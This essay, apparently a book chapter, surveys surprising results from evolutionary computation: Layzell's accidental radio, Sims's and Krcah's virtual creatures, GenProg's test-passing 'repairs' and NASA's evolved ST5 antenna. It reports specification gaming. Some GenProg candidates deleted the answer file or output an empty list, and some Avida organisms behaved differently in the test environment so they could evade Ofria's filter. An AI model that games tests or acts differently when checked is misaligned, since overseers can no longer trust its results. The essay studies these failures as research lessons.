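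A radio receiver needs an aerial, and an aerial supplies so little current that the input has to draw almost none. In the radio circuits, copper tracks on the board served as the aerial. They were connected to an open switch, whose impedance (its opposition to the flow of current) of at least 100 million ohms kept that draw small enough. Many circuits that did not oscillate were similarly sensitive. If someone held a hand near the board, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

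The press made the radio more prominent than it had been in the experiment. Graham-Rowe's *New Scientist* report, *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (2002), presents it as the winner after several thousand generations and does not mention the ten successful runs. It does say that exhaustive testing had identified one long track as the aerial. Jon Bird guessed, in a comment to Graham-Rowe, that there was "probably one sudden key mutation" that let the circuit pick up radio frequencies.

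*AI Finds A Way* says the circuit earned a near-perfect score because the rule rewarded any output amplitude that looked stable. This explanation merges two parts of the formula. If *a* is in volts, like the rest of the sum, an output of 50 millivolts earns only 0.05 points for amplitude, so the radio circuits must have earned most of their high scores from the other term, by outputting a signal close enough to the target frequency for two milliseconds.

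### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

Other circuits on the board also depended on things that Layzell did not regard as part of them. In an earlier experiment he had evolved NOT gates, which output the opposite of their input. One gate behaved almost perfectly on the oscilloscope even though it lacked the connection to the board's 0-volt line that it should have needed. The current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope, and the gate stopped working when Layzell unplugged the instrument.

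Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, but the circuits apparently reacted to tiny disturbances that got through. After the computer reloaded them, they worked again whether the iron was on or off. However, they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading them. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuits needed some starting condition, such as a charge left in a particular place, that only the original order produced.

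These cases show how hard it is to list in advance everything a circuit on a real board might use. When Layzell simulated the NOT gate with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, it worked. But he knew to add the resistor only because the real gate had failed without the oscilloscope.

### The claim about new sensors

Bird and Layzell used the radio to make a larger argument about how sense organs arise. One of the small bones in the human middle ear descends from a bone that belonged to the gill apparatus of fish and later propped up the jaw. Natural evolution can put an existing part to a new use because the part has many physical properties besides those that matter for its current job. Most researchers who evolved sensors for robots had prevented this by choosing the types of sensor in advance and varying only their number, range or position.

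Bird and Layzell think a simulation has the same limitation. The programmer has to state how each stimulus affects each sensor, and includes only the stimuli that seem relevant, so the program can select only from those. They argue that a new sensor arises when "a device, rather than an experimenter" determines which of the countless disturbances in its surroundings are useful. They name three requirements: the device must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus.

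*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) is a little more optimistic about simulation. It considers worlds with several kinds of simulated physics and components that link one kind to another. Organisms could combine these components into sensors that the designer had not programmed. This would answer the objection that a simulation can only select from a list of finished sensors. But the designer would still have to program the physics and the linking components, whereas nobody had to program the radio waves in Layzell's laboratory.

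### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in this way, which the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew in a dish. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) describes the apparatus as a set of small platinum electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate, with a limited supply of electric current. Threads of iron form where the most current flows. They conduct better than the liquid, so they draw more current, while threads that carry none dissolve. The threads therefore compete for the limited supply.

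One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his friend Stafford Beer tried to make such a network respond to sound. They measured its electrical response and rewarded it with extra current, which allowed more threads to grow but did not determine their shape. Towards morning they hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the traffic. Beer remembered Pask saying, as he watched the dish, "It's growing an ear." In further experiments Pask took about half a day to train a network to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, and he grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity.

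The evidence for the ear is weaker than the evidence for the radio. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the network, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication.

### How much Layzell had decided

Layzell chose a fitness function that rewarded amplitude. Bird and Layzell say that evolution took advantage of this reward, which raises the question of how much of the radio's design came from that function.

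The reward for amplitude favoured amplifiers. This was a sensible first step towards an oscillator, which is essentially an amplifier that feeds part of its output back into its input. A radio receiver also needs an amplifier, with an aerial supplying its input, so Layzell's decision to reward amplitude helps to explain why both kinds of circuit appeared. It doesn't explain why some took their signal from the air, which also required nearby PCs, tracks that could act as an aerial, and switches with a very high impedance when open.

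Layzell also determined what counted as a useful signal, through the formula and the length of the test. The formula rewarded a frequency near 25 kHz that stayed steady for two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A longer test would probably have exposed the fluctuations and lowered the radio circuits' scores. Layzell left open which physical stimulus would meet that standard and how it would enter the circuit. Bird and Layzell's claim is sound if it is limited to the stimulus and its route into the circuit.

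Pask's ear fits their wording less well than the radio does, because Pask proposed sound as the stimulus before the experiment began, and the network only had to grow a structure that responded to it. In Layzell's experiment, nobody had asked for a circuit that received anything. But Pask's network learned to distinguish two tones, as an ear would, while the radio circuits only passed an amplified signal to the output.

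Bird and Layzell go further and call both devices "epistemically autonomous", a term from the theorist Peter Cariani. They mean that the devices are not restricted to information channels an experimenter specified, and the radio meets that condition. *Online adaptation in robots as biological development provides phenotypic plasticity* (2020) explains Cariani's idea more strictly, as an agent's ability to form standards of relevance that differ from those its designer imposed. The radio circuits did not do this, since the same formula scored every candidate in every generation.

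Braccini (2024) argues in *Metasensor* that artificial systems, unlike natural ones, can evolve sensors only if a designer explicitly makes this possible. Layzell did so by building a board with few restrictions and testing every candidate on it, although he was trying to get an oscillator, not a sensor. Braccini notes that researchers have done little work on evolving sensors since Pask's and Thompson's experiments, and proposes giving robots an extra layer of broadband sensors whose signals they would learn to interpret. Here too, a person would decide what range of signals the robots could receive.

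### What Layzell fixed, and what he and Bird did with the radio

Before the runs, Layzell fixed the board, the ten transistors, the ban on capacitors, the target frequency, the scoring rule and the two-millisecond test. He expected any successful circuit to be an oscillator, perhaps one that used some stray property of the hardware to keep time. He was surprised that a circuit could score well by relaying a signal from a computer. He told Salon (*When machines breed*, 2004) that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", as one might when a child solves a common problem in an original way.

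Judged by the task, the radio was an exploit, and nobody could have used it as an oscillator. Bird and Layzell kept it as evidence for their argument about sensors. Bird told Salon that he saw it as an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that helps people think about a problem.

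## Virtual creatures and repaired programs: what the collected anecdotes show

Thompson and Layzell tested their candidates on physical hardware, which has many properties that nobody listed in advance. Most evolutionary algorithms run entirely in software, where people have written the laws of physics as well as the scoring rule, but they produce surprises too. Lehman and colleagues posted a collection of these surprises in 2018, which they believed was the first of its kind, and published it in a journal in 2020.

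### How the collection came about

Researchers had long told these stories at conferences but rarely published them. The odd result usually had nothing to do with the research question, and scientific articles tend to describe only the experiments that worked. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in the field and received 90 submissions. They published 32 anecdotes and made everyone who contributed to a chosen submission a co-author.

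"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its anecdotes into four rough categories. In the first, "misspecified fitness functions", the score measured something other than what the experimenter wanted. In the second, "unintended debugging", high-scoring candidates depended on a fault in the software or hardware that nobody had noticed. The third contains legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenter thought possible or likely. The fourth contains results that resemble something in nature, such as the parasites in Tom Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. The parasites had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead.

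The collection shows that such surprises have happened in many laboratories over several decades, but not how often. The organisers asked for surprises and then picked what they call a "greatest hits" selection, so experiments that went as planned were left out. They nevertheless conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". That may well be true, and it matches their experience, but 32 stories can't establish it without a count of uneventful runs. They suggest surveying people in the field, but admit that a survey would also depend on people's own reports of surprise.

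Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, but they also argue that experimenters are well placed to report whether they were surprised. This is reasonable at the time of the surprise, but some of the accounts describe events from twenty years earlier, and hindsight can also distort people's memory of what they expected. Older records support several of the stories. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating", and two of the other cases below were public by 2005 and 2013. The collection is less reliable where it retells other people's work. It presents as fact the electromagnetic coupling that Thompson, who is not a co-author, had offered only as a possibility.

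### Sims's towers and Krcah's poles

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature's body evolved together with the network that controlled its joints. Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snakelike movements.

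His early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some also somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further. Taller creatures scored higher because, if the base of a rigid tower stays in place, toppling moves the tower's centre sideways by half its height. A four-metre tower covers two metres, or 0.2 metres per second over the ten seconds, and an eight-metre tower scores twice as much. A single mutation can lengthen a block, while walking requires suitable joints and a controller that moves them in a useful order.

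Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse before he measured its speed. He first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest point. He could then keep the same definition of speed, because a creature could no longer gain speed by starting tall. In his swimming score, he also made explicit what he meant by swimming fast. The score used the greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles earned little, and gave extra weight to the end of the test, so one strong push at the beginning was not enough.

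Peter Krcah, working later with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test:

F₁ = max over t of c(t)

where c(t) is the height of the centre of gravity at time t. This typically gave creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. If such a creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, its score is about 14.5 cm. A motionless tower 30 cm tall scores 15 cm. Some of Krcah's runs did indeed produce tall towers that never moved.

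He then measured the block that was closest to the ground at the start, and scored each creature by the greatest height that this block reached:

F₂ = max over t of b(t)

where b(t) is the height of that block. A motionless tower now scored zero. The new runs produced some very tall creatures whose scores were nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah learned why only when he watched them move. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start, the creature kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that the program was measuring.

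Sims had scored jumping by the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If the program decides afresh at each moment which part is lowest, the formula becomes

F₃ = max over t of (min over i of hᵢ(t))

where hᵢ(t) is the height of part i. While a pole somersaults, its head is on or near the ground, so the inner minimum stays close to zero. A creature scores well under F₃ only if all of its parts are off the ground at once, which is much nearer to what people mean by a jump. All three formulas look like sensible translations of "jump high", and the weakness of the second is hard to see until someone imagines the pole.

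### GenProg and the empty list

GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, evolves repairs for faulty programs. The user supplies a program and a set of tests, and each candidate repair's fitness depends on which tests it passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers out of order.

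A correct sorting program's output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. The testers had written down only the first condition. A human programmer would have taken the second for granted, so tests like these can work well enough when people write the programs.

Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, described this case and several like it. One of GenProg's first tasks was to repair a small web server with a security hole in the feature that accepts data from visitors. Five tests covered the server's ordinary functions, but none used that feature, and GenProg removed it. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. In another project, the tests compared each candidate's output with a file of correct answers, and one candidate deleted the file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues add that the other candidates in the population also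 got perfect scores after the deletion. A limit on processor time, meant to catch endless loops, let through programs that slept forever.

Weimer advises people who write tests for such a system to ask whether a program that is empty, never finishes, or always crashes could pass. A program that always crashed had passed too, because GenProg and the test software for the PHP programming language decoded an error signal differently. Weimer asked his audience to imagine this at a company: "Whose 'fault' or 'responsibility' is this?" Two groups had each written working software, and the error was in how the two pieces of software were connected.

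According to Lehman and colleagues, a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to improved programs in all these cases. A larger study, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), was less encouraging. It examined the repairs that GenProg had produced for a standard set of 105 defects, which gave a rate that the anecdotes lack.

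| Result | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Defects in the set | 105 |
| Defects that GenProg reportedly repaired | 55 |
| Defects with a patch that gave correct output on the original tests | 18 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 |

The number fell from 55 to 18 because some test scripts checked only whether the program reported an error when it finished, not what it had output. Of the 110 patches that gave correct output on the tests, 104 amounted to removing functionality, as with the web server.

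Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and repeated the runs that had gone wrong. This time GenProg produced no patches. The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that GenProg couldn't reach the correct repair, because it makes changes by rearranging, copying and deleting existing code. The other is that the search had nothing to guide it. Most of the faulty programs initially failed only one test, so a candidate halfway to a repair scored no better than the original, as with Toffoli's half-built cameras.

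These figures come from one tool and one set of defects, 36 of which Qi and colleagues judged to be deliberate changes to the software, not bugs. Still, they show that fixing a flaw in the scoring may leave the experimenter with no solution instead of the right one.

### Free energy and carbon atoms on one point

A simulator has to advance time in small steps. The first version of Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which takes the speeds and forces at the beginning of a step and treats them as constant until the next. This adds a little energy to anything that swings back and forth. For a weight on a spring without friction, each step multiplies the energy by

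1 + (ωh)²

where ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step. If the weight swings ten times as fast, ωh is 0.1 and the energy grows by 1% per step, a hundred times as much. A block creature in water is more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the error likewise gets worse with faster motion.

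When Sims selected for swimming speed, some creatures evolved that rapidly twitched small parts of their bodies and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. This happened because of errors in the simulator's method of calculating motion, which had seemed adequate because the errors were negligible in typical movement. The simulator Sims eventually described in print used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. His jumping runs exposed a second fault, in the code for collisions. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

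William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm used the model's energy calculation to score each arrangement. The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy by placing every atom at the same point.

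Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" and that Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists changed the model so that atoms could not overlap. In the next run, the algorithm again produced very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

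Lehman and colleagues classify this story as a misspecified fitness function, but it could equally be classified as unintended debugging, because the faulty simulator was the fitness function. The two groups shared the blame, because Punch's team had written the search, the physicists had written the fitness function, and neither had thought of putting all the atoms in one place.

### Ofria's three attempts to stop his organisms improving

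Avida is a software world in which small programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves and compete. It normally has no fitness function of the usual kind. Instead, organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. An organism can run faster by performing certain tasks with numbers it receives as input. Discover (2005) reported that the software records every mutation in every organism, so it is well suited to experiments that would be impossible with bacteria.

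Charles Ofria, who ran the Michigan State laboratory that developed Avida, was studying evolution at high mutation rates. In related experiments that Caltech described, researchers took twelve pairs of organisms and let each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. As the rate rose, the advantage shifted to the slower-copying organism, apparently because mutations harmed it less. Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from the benefits of faster copying, so he tried to stop the copying rate from improving.

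Ofria had the system pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. He expected the copying rate in the main population to stay level. It did at first, but then it began to rise.

After some confusion, he found that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. *Testing Darwin*, an earlier news item from 2005, reports instead that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. Either response would have concealed a mutant's advantage.

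Ofria's second attempt gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but the copying rate kept rising. Organisms now evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability p on any one occasion. It gets through the test if it happens not to perform the task, which has probability 1 − p, and it benefits afterwards if it does, which has probability p. The chance of both is

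p(1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half, the value that Lehman and colleagues use as their example. At that value the chance is only one in four. But the system tested only new mutants, so one that got through could go on to produce exact copies that faced no test.

Ofria finally succeeded by having the system track the copying rate along each line of descent and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The first two versions had tested a sample of each organism's behaviour elsewhere, whereas this one checked for faster copying where the organisms lived.

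Sims and Krcah each wanted a particular behaviour and got an easier substitute. Ofria, by contrast, was trying to prevent faster copying. It evolved anyway because Avida's ordinary competition favoured fast copiers and his filter left them a way to survive.

### The elbow walker and the step counter

Some of the anecdotes describe results that the experimenters welcomed. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues presented a method that lets a damaged robot find a new way to walk in under two minutes. Before any damage occurred, they used a simulator to evolve many different gaits for their six-legged robot, so that it would have alternatives to try if a leg broke.

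To make the gaits differ, the team described each one by six numbers, the fraction of time each of the six feet touched the ground. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible combinations into cells and keeps the fastest gait found for each cell. With five levels for each foot, for instance, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. In one cell all six numbers are zero, so no foot ever touches the ground. The team assumed this cell would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

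The simulated robot began on its feet, and the score would have counted that contact if Cully's team had not told the program to ignore the first few tenths of a second. The team wanted to measure the settled rhythm of a gait, not how it started, but the decision also allowed a welcome solution that they had not imagined. Sims had left the opening moments out of his score too, which removed an unwanted solution.

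Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a winding trail of nutrients. An organism could sense whether there was a nutrient beneath it and whether the trail turned left or right, but not where the trail ended. It gained points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off. The researchers therefore thought that even the best organism would have to take one step too many to find the end. In one run, however, an organism achieved a perfect score. The researchers analysed it and found that it counted its steps and stopped after a fixed number, exactly at the end of the trail.

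### Surprises that defeat an aim and surprises that fulfil it

The four categories mostly describe where a surprise came from, but whether the result met the experimenter's aim matters more for authorship. Some surprises satisfy the scoring rule but defeat the aim behind it, as Sims's towers and the empty list did. Others satisfy both in a way that nobody foresaw, as the elbow walker did with a behaviour that the team had thought impossible.

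Sims could truthfully say that he had wanted something other than the towers he got. Cully's team could say that they had wanted a fast gait for every cell and got one, although they had not thought of walking on elbows. So the first kind of surprise tends to raise questions of blame, and the second questions of credit. In both cases the program kept the candidates that scored well, so we can tell the two apart only if we know what the people wanted.

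The step counter worked only on trails of the right length, so the organism relied on a regularity in its test conditions. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune found a similar reliance in neural networks they evolved to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by alternately eating and refusing, and high-scoring networks made no use of most of what they could sense. Lehman and colleagues list this as a misspecified fitness function and the step counter as an elegant solution. The classification makes sense, because Ellefsen's team wanted to study learning and the networks could score well without it, while Grabowski's team wanted organisms that could navigate a trail. But if Grabowski's team had wanted organisms that could cope with trails of any length, the step counter would have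 been an exploit.

A result can also serve one aim and defeat another. In a project on moving a small box around a table, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box about clumsily. They used the algorithm MAP-Elites to find ways of moving the box to as many places as possible. It did so, with movements that struck the box in just the right way to force the gripper's fingers apart, after which the gripper held the box firmly. The researchers learned nothing about what an arm could do without gripping, which they had also wanted to see.

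Sometimes nobody has set the goal beforehand. Removing functionality can be a correct repair, although it typically looks like a bad one. Qi and colleagues built a system that could do nothing else, and it found correct patches for three of the 105 defects. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's developers, describes a repair to the directory server OpenLDAP that deleted a faulty loop for checking very large request tags. The repaired program could handle tags only up to 127, but OpenLDAP defines only 30, so in practice it behaved like the version OpenLDAP's own developers had fixed. Le Goues and colleagues argue that losing a feature may be acceptable when a security hole is severe and nobody is available to fix it properly. Whether the web server without its data feature was a failed repair therefore depends partly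 on who was running the server and what they needed it for.

### What the patches added

Each patch added a rule that the experimenter had left unstated. Sims first rewarded speed, then revised his test to exclude speed that came from falling. The sorting test had not required the output to contain the original numbers. The physicists knew that atoms do not sit on top of each other, but saw no need to include this in the program until after the first run. Lehman and colleagues observe that experts often fail to exclude a solution because it is too ridiculous to occur to them. Another of their examples is an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

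The experimenters made these additions in different places. Krcah changed the fitness function. Sims changed the test conditions for walking and the simulated physics for swimming, and Ellefsen's team only had to shuffle the order of the objects. An experimenter can therefore make the rules reflect an aim more fully without changing the fitness function.

But almost all the patches were prohibitions. Letting a creature collapse before the test prevents it from gaining speed by falling, but doesn't specify how it should walk. After Sims made that change, his runs produced creatures that shuffled, hopped, rocked themselves forward or crawled like inchworms. He had specified more of the goal, but the search still produced the bodies and movements.

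The table sets out what the experimenters fixed, what they expected, what surprised them and what they did next.

| Case | Fixed beforehand | Expected | Surprise | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, walking | Simulated physics; average speed over ten seconds | Limbs or snakelike motion | Tall creatures that fell over | Let creatures collapse before timing |
| Krcah, jumping | Height of the centre of gravity, later of the lowest starting block | Higher jumps | Motionless towers, then somersaulting poles | Changed the score, then watched the creatures |
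| Lincoln Laboratory, sorting | Tests that the output was in order | A repaired sorting program | A program that output an empty list | Added tests |
| Punch and the physicists | Energy model for carbon | A new cage-like structure | All atoms on one point | Patched the model once, then stopped |
| Ofria, copying rate | A filter against faster mutants | A level copying rate | Organisms that were inactive during the test | Revised the filter until it worked |
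| Cully, six-legged robot | Fastest gait for each pattern of foot contact | An empty cell for zero contact | Walking on elbows | Showed the gait in a video of the results |
| Grabowski, nutrient trail | The senses, the rewards and the penalty | One step too many at the end | An organism that counted its steps | Analysed it and published a case study |

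## NASA's ST5 antenna: an unexpected shape that engineers tested and flew

On 22 March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, each carrying an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had shaped. Like the elbow-walking gait, the antenna was unexpected but did what its users wanted. It also had to carry a spacecraft's commands and data, so engineers had to decide whether to rely on a shape that no designer had worked out.

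Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a mission to test new technology in orbit. Each satellite was about 53 cm across, weighed about 25 kg with fuel, and had one antenna on top and another underneath.

### What the antenna had to do

NASA first planned an orbit about 35,000 km above Earth. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the antenna requirements for that orbit. The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams, and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm in height and diameter.

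The antenna also had to cover a wide band of directions. An antenna's gain is the strength of its signal in a given direction, compared with that of an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The ST5 engineers measured gain in dBic, a decibel scale for circularly polarised waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. On this scale, 0 means equal strength, 3 means about double and −5 means about a third. The antenna needed a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the satellite's axis.

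Finally, the antenna had to reflect little of the signal at the point where the cable met the antenna. Engineers measure this reflection with the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is 1 when nothing is reflected. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, which mean that about 0.8% and 4% of the power is reflected.

NASA had given the antenna contract to the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University. The laboratory's engineers used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound around a common axis. At the same time, a group led by Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center worked independently on an evolved antenna.

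### An arm built by commands

Drawing on past experience with wire antennas, Lohn's team restricted the search to antennas with four identical arms, each a quarter turn from the next. Each genotype described one arm, and the program copied that arm three times.

The team used two genetic algorithms. The first used a list of coordinates as the genotype and did not let the arm branch, so four straight segments took 12 numbers. The second used a small program as the genotype, written in a language modelled on LOGO, in which the user draws lines by steering a "turtle". The command forward(length, radius) adds a straight piece of wire and moves to its far end. Three rotate commands, one each for the x, y and z axes, turn the direction of travel.

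Every arm starts from a vertical feed wire 0.4 cm long. For example, the command rotate-x(0.52) tilts the direction of the next piece of wire by 0.52 radians, or about 30 degrees, and forward(1.0, 0.032) then adds a centimetre of wire with a radius of 0.032 cm. The commands form a tree, and the wire forks wherever the tree does. The best genotype contained runs of up to a dozen rotations, although two are enough to set the angle between two pieces of wire.

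### Simulating and scoring the candidates

The team predicted each candidate's performance with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4 (NEC4), an established simulator. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made simulating all of it very slow, so the program modeled every candidate on an infinite metal sheet. The team later checked the results on a sheet with the shape and size of the satellite's top. *Computer scientists at NASA are building software programs that design hardware*, an article about the Ames group, describes the software as designing an antenna as if it were bolted to its spacecraft, which was only roughly true in these runs.

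The branching algorithm also allowed for imprecise manufacturing. It simulated each candidate several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. A design that worked only if someone bent the wire perfectly would therefore score badly.

The fitness function multiplied three terms, and lower scores were better:

F = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

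The VSWR term is the product of the VSWRs at the two frequencies, with two adjustments. Values below 1.1 count as 1.1, so there is no reward for improving further. Any excess over 1.25 when receiving, or 1.15 when transmitting, counts three times. The other terms use the gain g in about 800 directions, spaced five degrees apart:

gain term = 1 + 0.1 × Σ max(0, 0.5 − g)

outlier term = 1 + 0.1 × (number of directions where g is below 0.01)

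An antenna with no faults scores 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21. Suppose another has a VSWR of 1.4 when receiving and 1.1 when transmitting, and a gain of −0.5 dBic in ten directions. Its VSWR term is 1.7 × 1.1 = 1.87 and its other two terms are both 2, so it scores 1.87 × 2 × 2 = 7.48.

This rule is close to a copy of the mission's requirements. Unlike Krcah, who had to turn "jump high" into a formula, the ST5 engineers had already stated what they wanted in measurable numbers. Lohn's team still had to use judgement. They set the gain target at 0.5 dBic instead of 0 to allow for simulation errors, and ignored the mission's further request for higher gain near the horizon.

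According to a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews, the program ran on 120 personal computers, took about ten hours and examined millions of designs.

### A new orbit

The team built the best antenna from each algorithm. The branching one, ST5-3-10, was tested at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves to prevent echoes. Lohn and colleagues reported that it fully met the requirements. However, its measured VSWR was slightly too high. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that correcting the mismatch would bring the VSWR within the limits.

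The mission's launch vehicle changed while an evolved antenna was going through flight qualification, the tests that hardware must pass before it can fly. The satellites would now orbit much lower, and the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic in directions within 40 degrees of the axis.

ST5-3-10 could not meet this requirement, and neither could any other antenna the program was able to describe. When four identical arms stand a quarter turn apart, their signals cancel along the axis, so a longer search would not have helped. The engineers recognised the problem as a consequence of the symmetry, and changed the encoding as well as the score. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe the revisions:

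| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Required gain | At least 0 dBic from 40 to 80 degrees | The same, plus at least −5 dBic from 0 to 40 degrees |
| Shapes allowed | Four identical arms, with branches in one algorithm | One arm without branches |
| Gain target in the score | 0.5 dBic everywhere | 2 dBic up to 80 degrees and −3 dBic beyond, with a weight for each angle |
| Third term of the score | Number of directions with too little gain | Unevenness of the gain around the axis |
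| Best antenna | ST5-3-10 | ST5-33-142-7 |

The engineers stopped using branches because branching antennas had been hard to build precisely. They added the term for unevenness because each satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, and an uneven pattern would make the signal rise and fall as the satellite turned.

The weights determined which directions mattered most. At angles up to 80 degrees from the axis, the penalty for a gain between 0 and 2 dBic was its shortfall from 2, and each decibel below 0 added three points. A gain of −1 dBic therefore had a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5 points before weighting. At the transmitting frequency, the weight was 4.0 at 70 degrees and 0.4 at 10 degrees, so those 5 points became 20 in the first direction and 2 in the second.

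Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) report that within a month of the change they had evolved and built two new antennas, and that both performed acceptably in tests. NASA chose one of them, a single wire with several bends, for the mission. According to Tech Briefs, flight-qualified copies went onto the spacecraft.

In the abstract of their later journal paper, *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) attribute the quick response to "adjusting our fitness function". This leaves out the more important decision to stop limiting the search to four-armed antennas. With only a new fitness function, the search would have produced the best four-armed antenna, which would still have had no signal along its axis.

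### Compared with the helix

Because each satellite carried two antennas, Linden and colleagues measured pairs of them on a mock-up of the spacecraft.

| Pair of antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

The satellites flew with one antenna of each kind, so 80% is the relevant figure for the mission. It may not apply exactly, because the published plot for the mixed pair labels the evolved antenna ST5-104.33, which is not the design that flew. ST5-104.33 may have been the other antenna built after the orbit changed.

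The evolved antenna was also simpler to build, because it did not need a phasing circuit, and its coverage was more even at the angles that mattered most. The team estimated that the first evolved antenna took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. That estimate almost certainly excludes the two years that NASA says its scientists spent developing the software. The software starts to save time overall with a second antenna, so the one-month redesign is better evidence of a saving than the original estimate.

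The team has described the comparison with the helix in different ways. In 2004 Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the evolved antenna for an award for results that rival human work. In their entry they called its performance "comparable" to that of the helix, but also argued that it met the mission's requirements and the helix did not. In the 2011 abstract, the team wrote that both of the first evolved antennas "outperformed" the helix. According to the earlier paper, the helix could fail the requirements and still be acceptable because the mission's managers were willing to accept a pattern closer to their additional wishes, with high gain near the horizon. The contractor designed for that pattern, so the two groups were partly solving different problems.

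Victor Sank was responsible for communications on ST5 and had no stake in the algorithm. He told Microwave Journal that if the mission team had known about evolved antennas earlier, it would have specified them for all six positions.

### Why engineers could trust it

Lohn's team understood their antenna better than Thompson and Layzell understood the tone discriminator. The physics of radio waves around a wire is well known, and a simulator can apply it to a wire of any shape. The team did not, however, have a designer's reason for each bend. Their papers show that the shape produces the required radiation pattern, but do not explain why.

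A good simulated score was not enough, because the shape might have exploited a mistake in the simulator, NEC4, as Sims's swimming creatures did in theirs. The chamber test measured a real antenna and did not depend on NEC4, so it would have shown a different pattern if the simulated one had been wrong.

Engineers could rely on tests instead of understanding why the design worked, partly because an antenna is simple to test. It is a piece of metal with no memory or feedback loops, so its response does not depend on what it received earlier. The ST5 antenna had to work at two frequencies, and engineers could turn it to measure its gain in every direction that mattered. These tests measured almost exactly what the users wanted, whereas GenProg's sorting tests had left out part of what its users wanted. The main remaining worries were whether the antenna would survive the launch and conditions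 in space, which flight qualification checks for any hardware, evolved or not.

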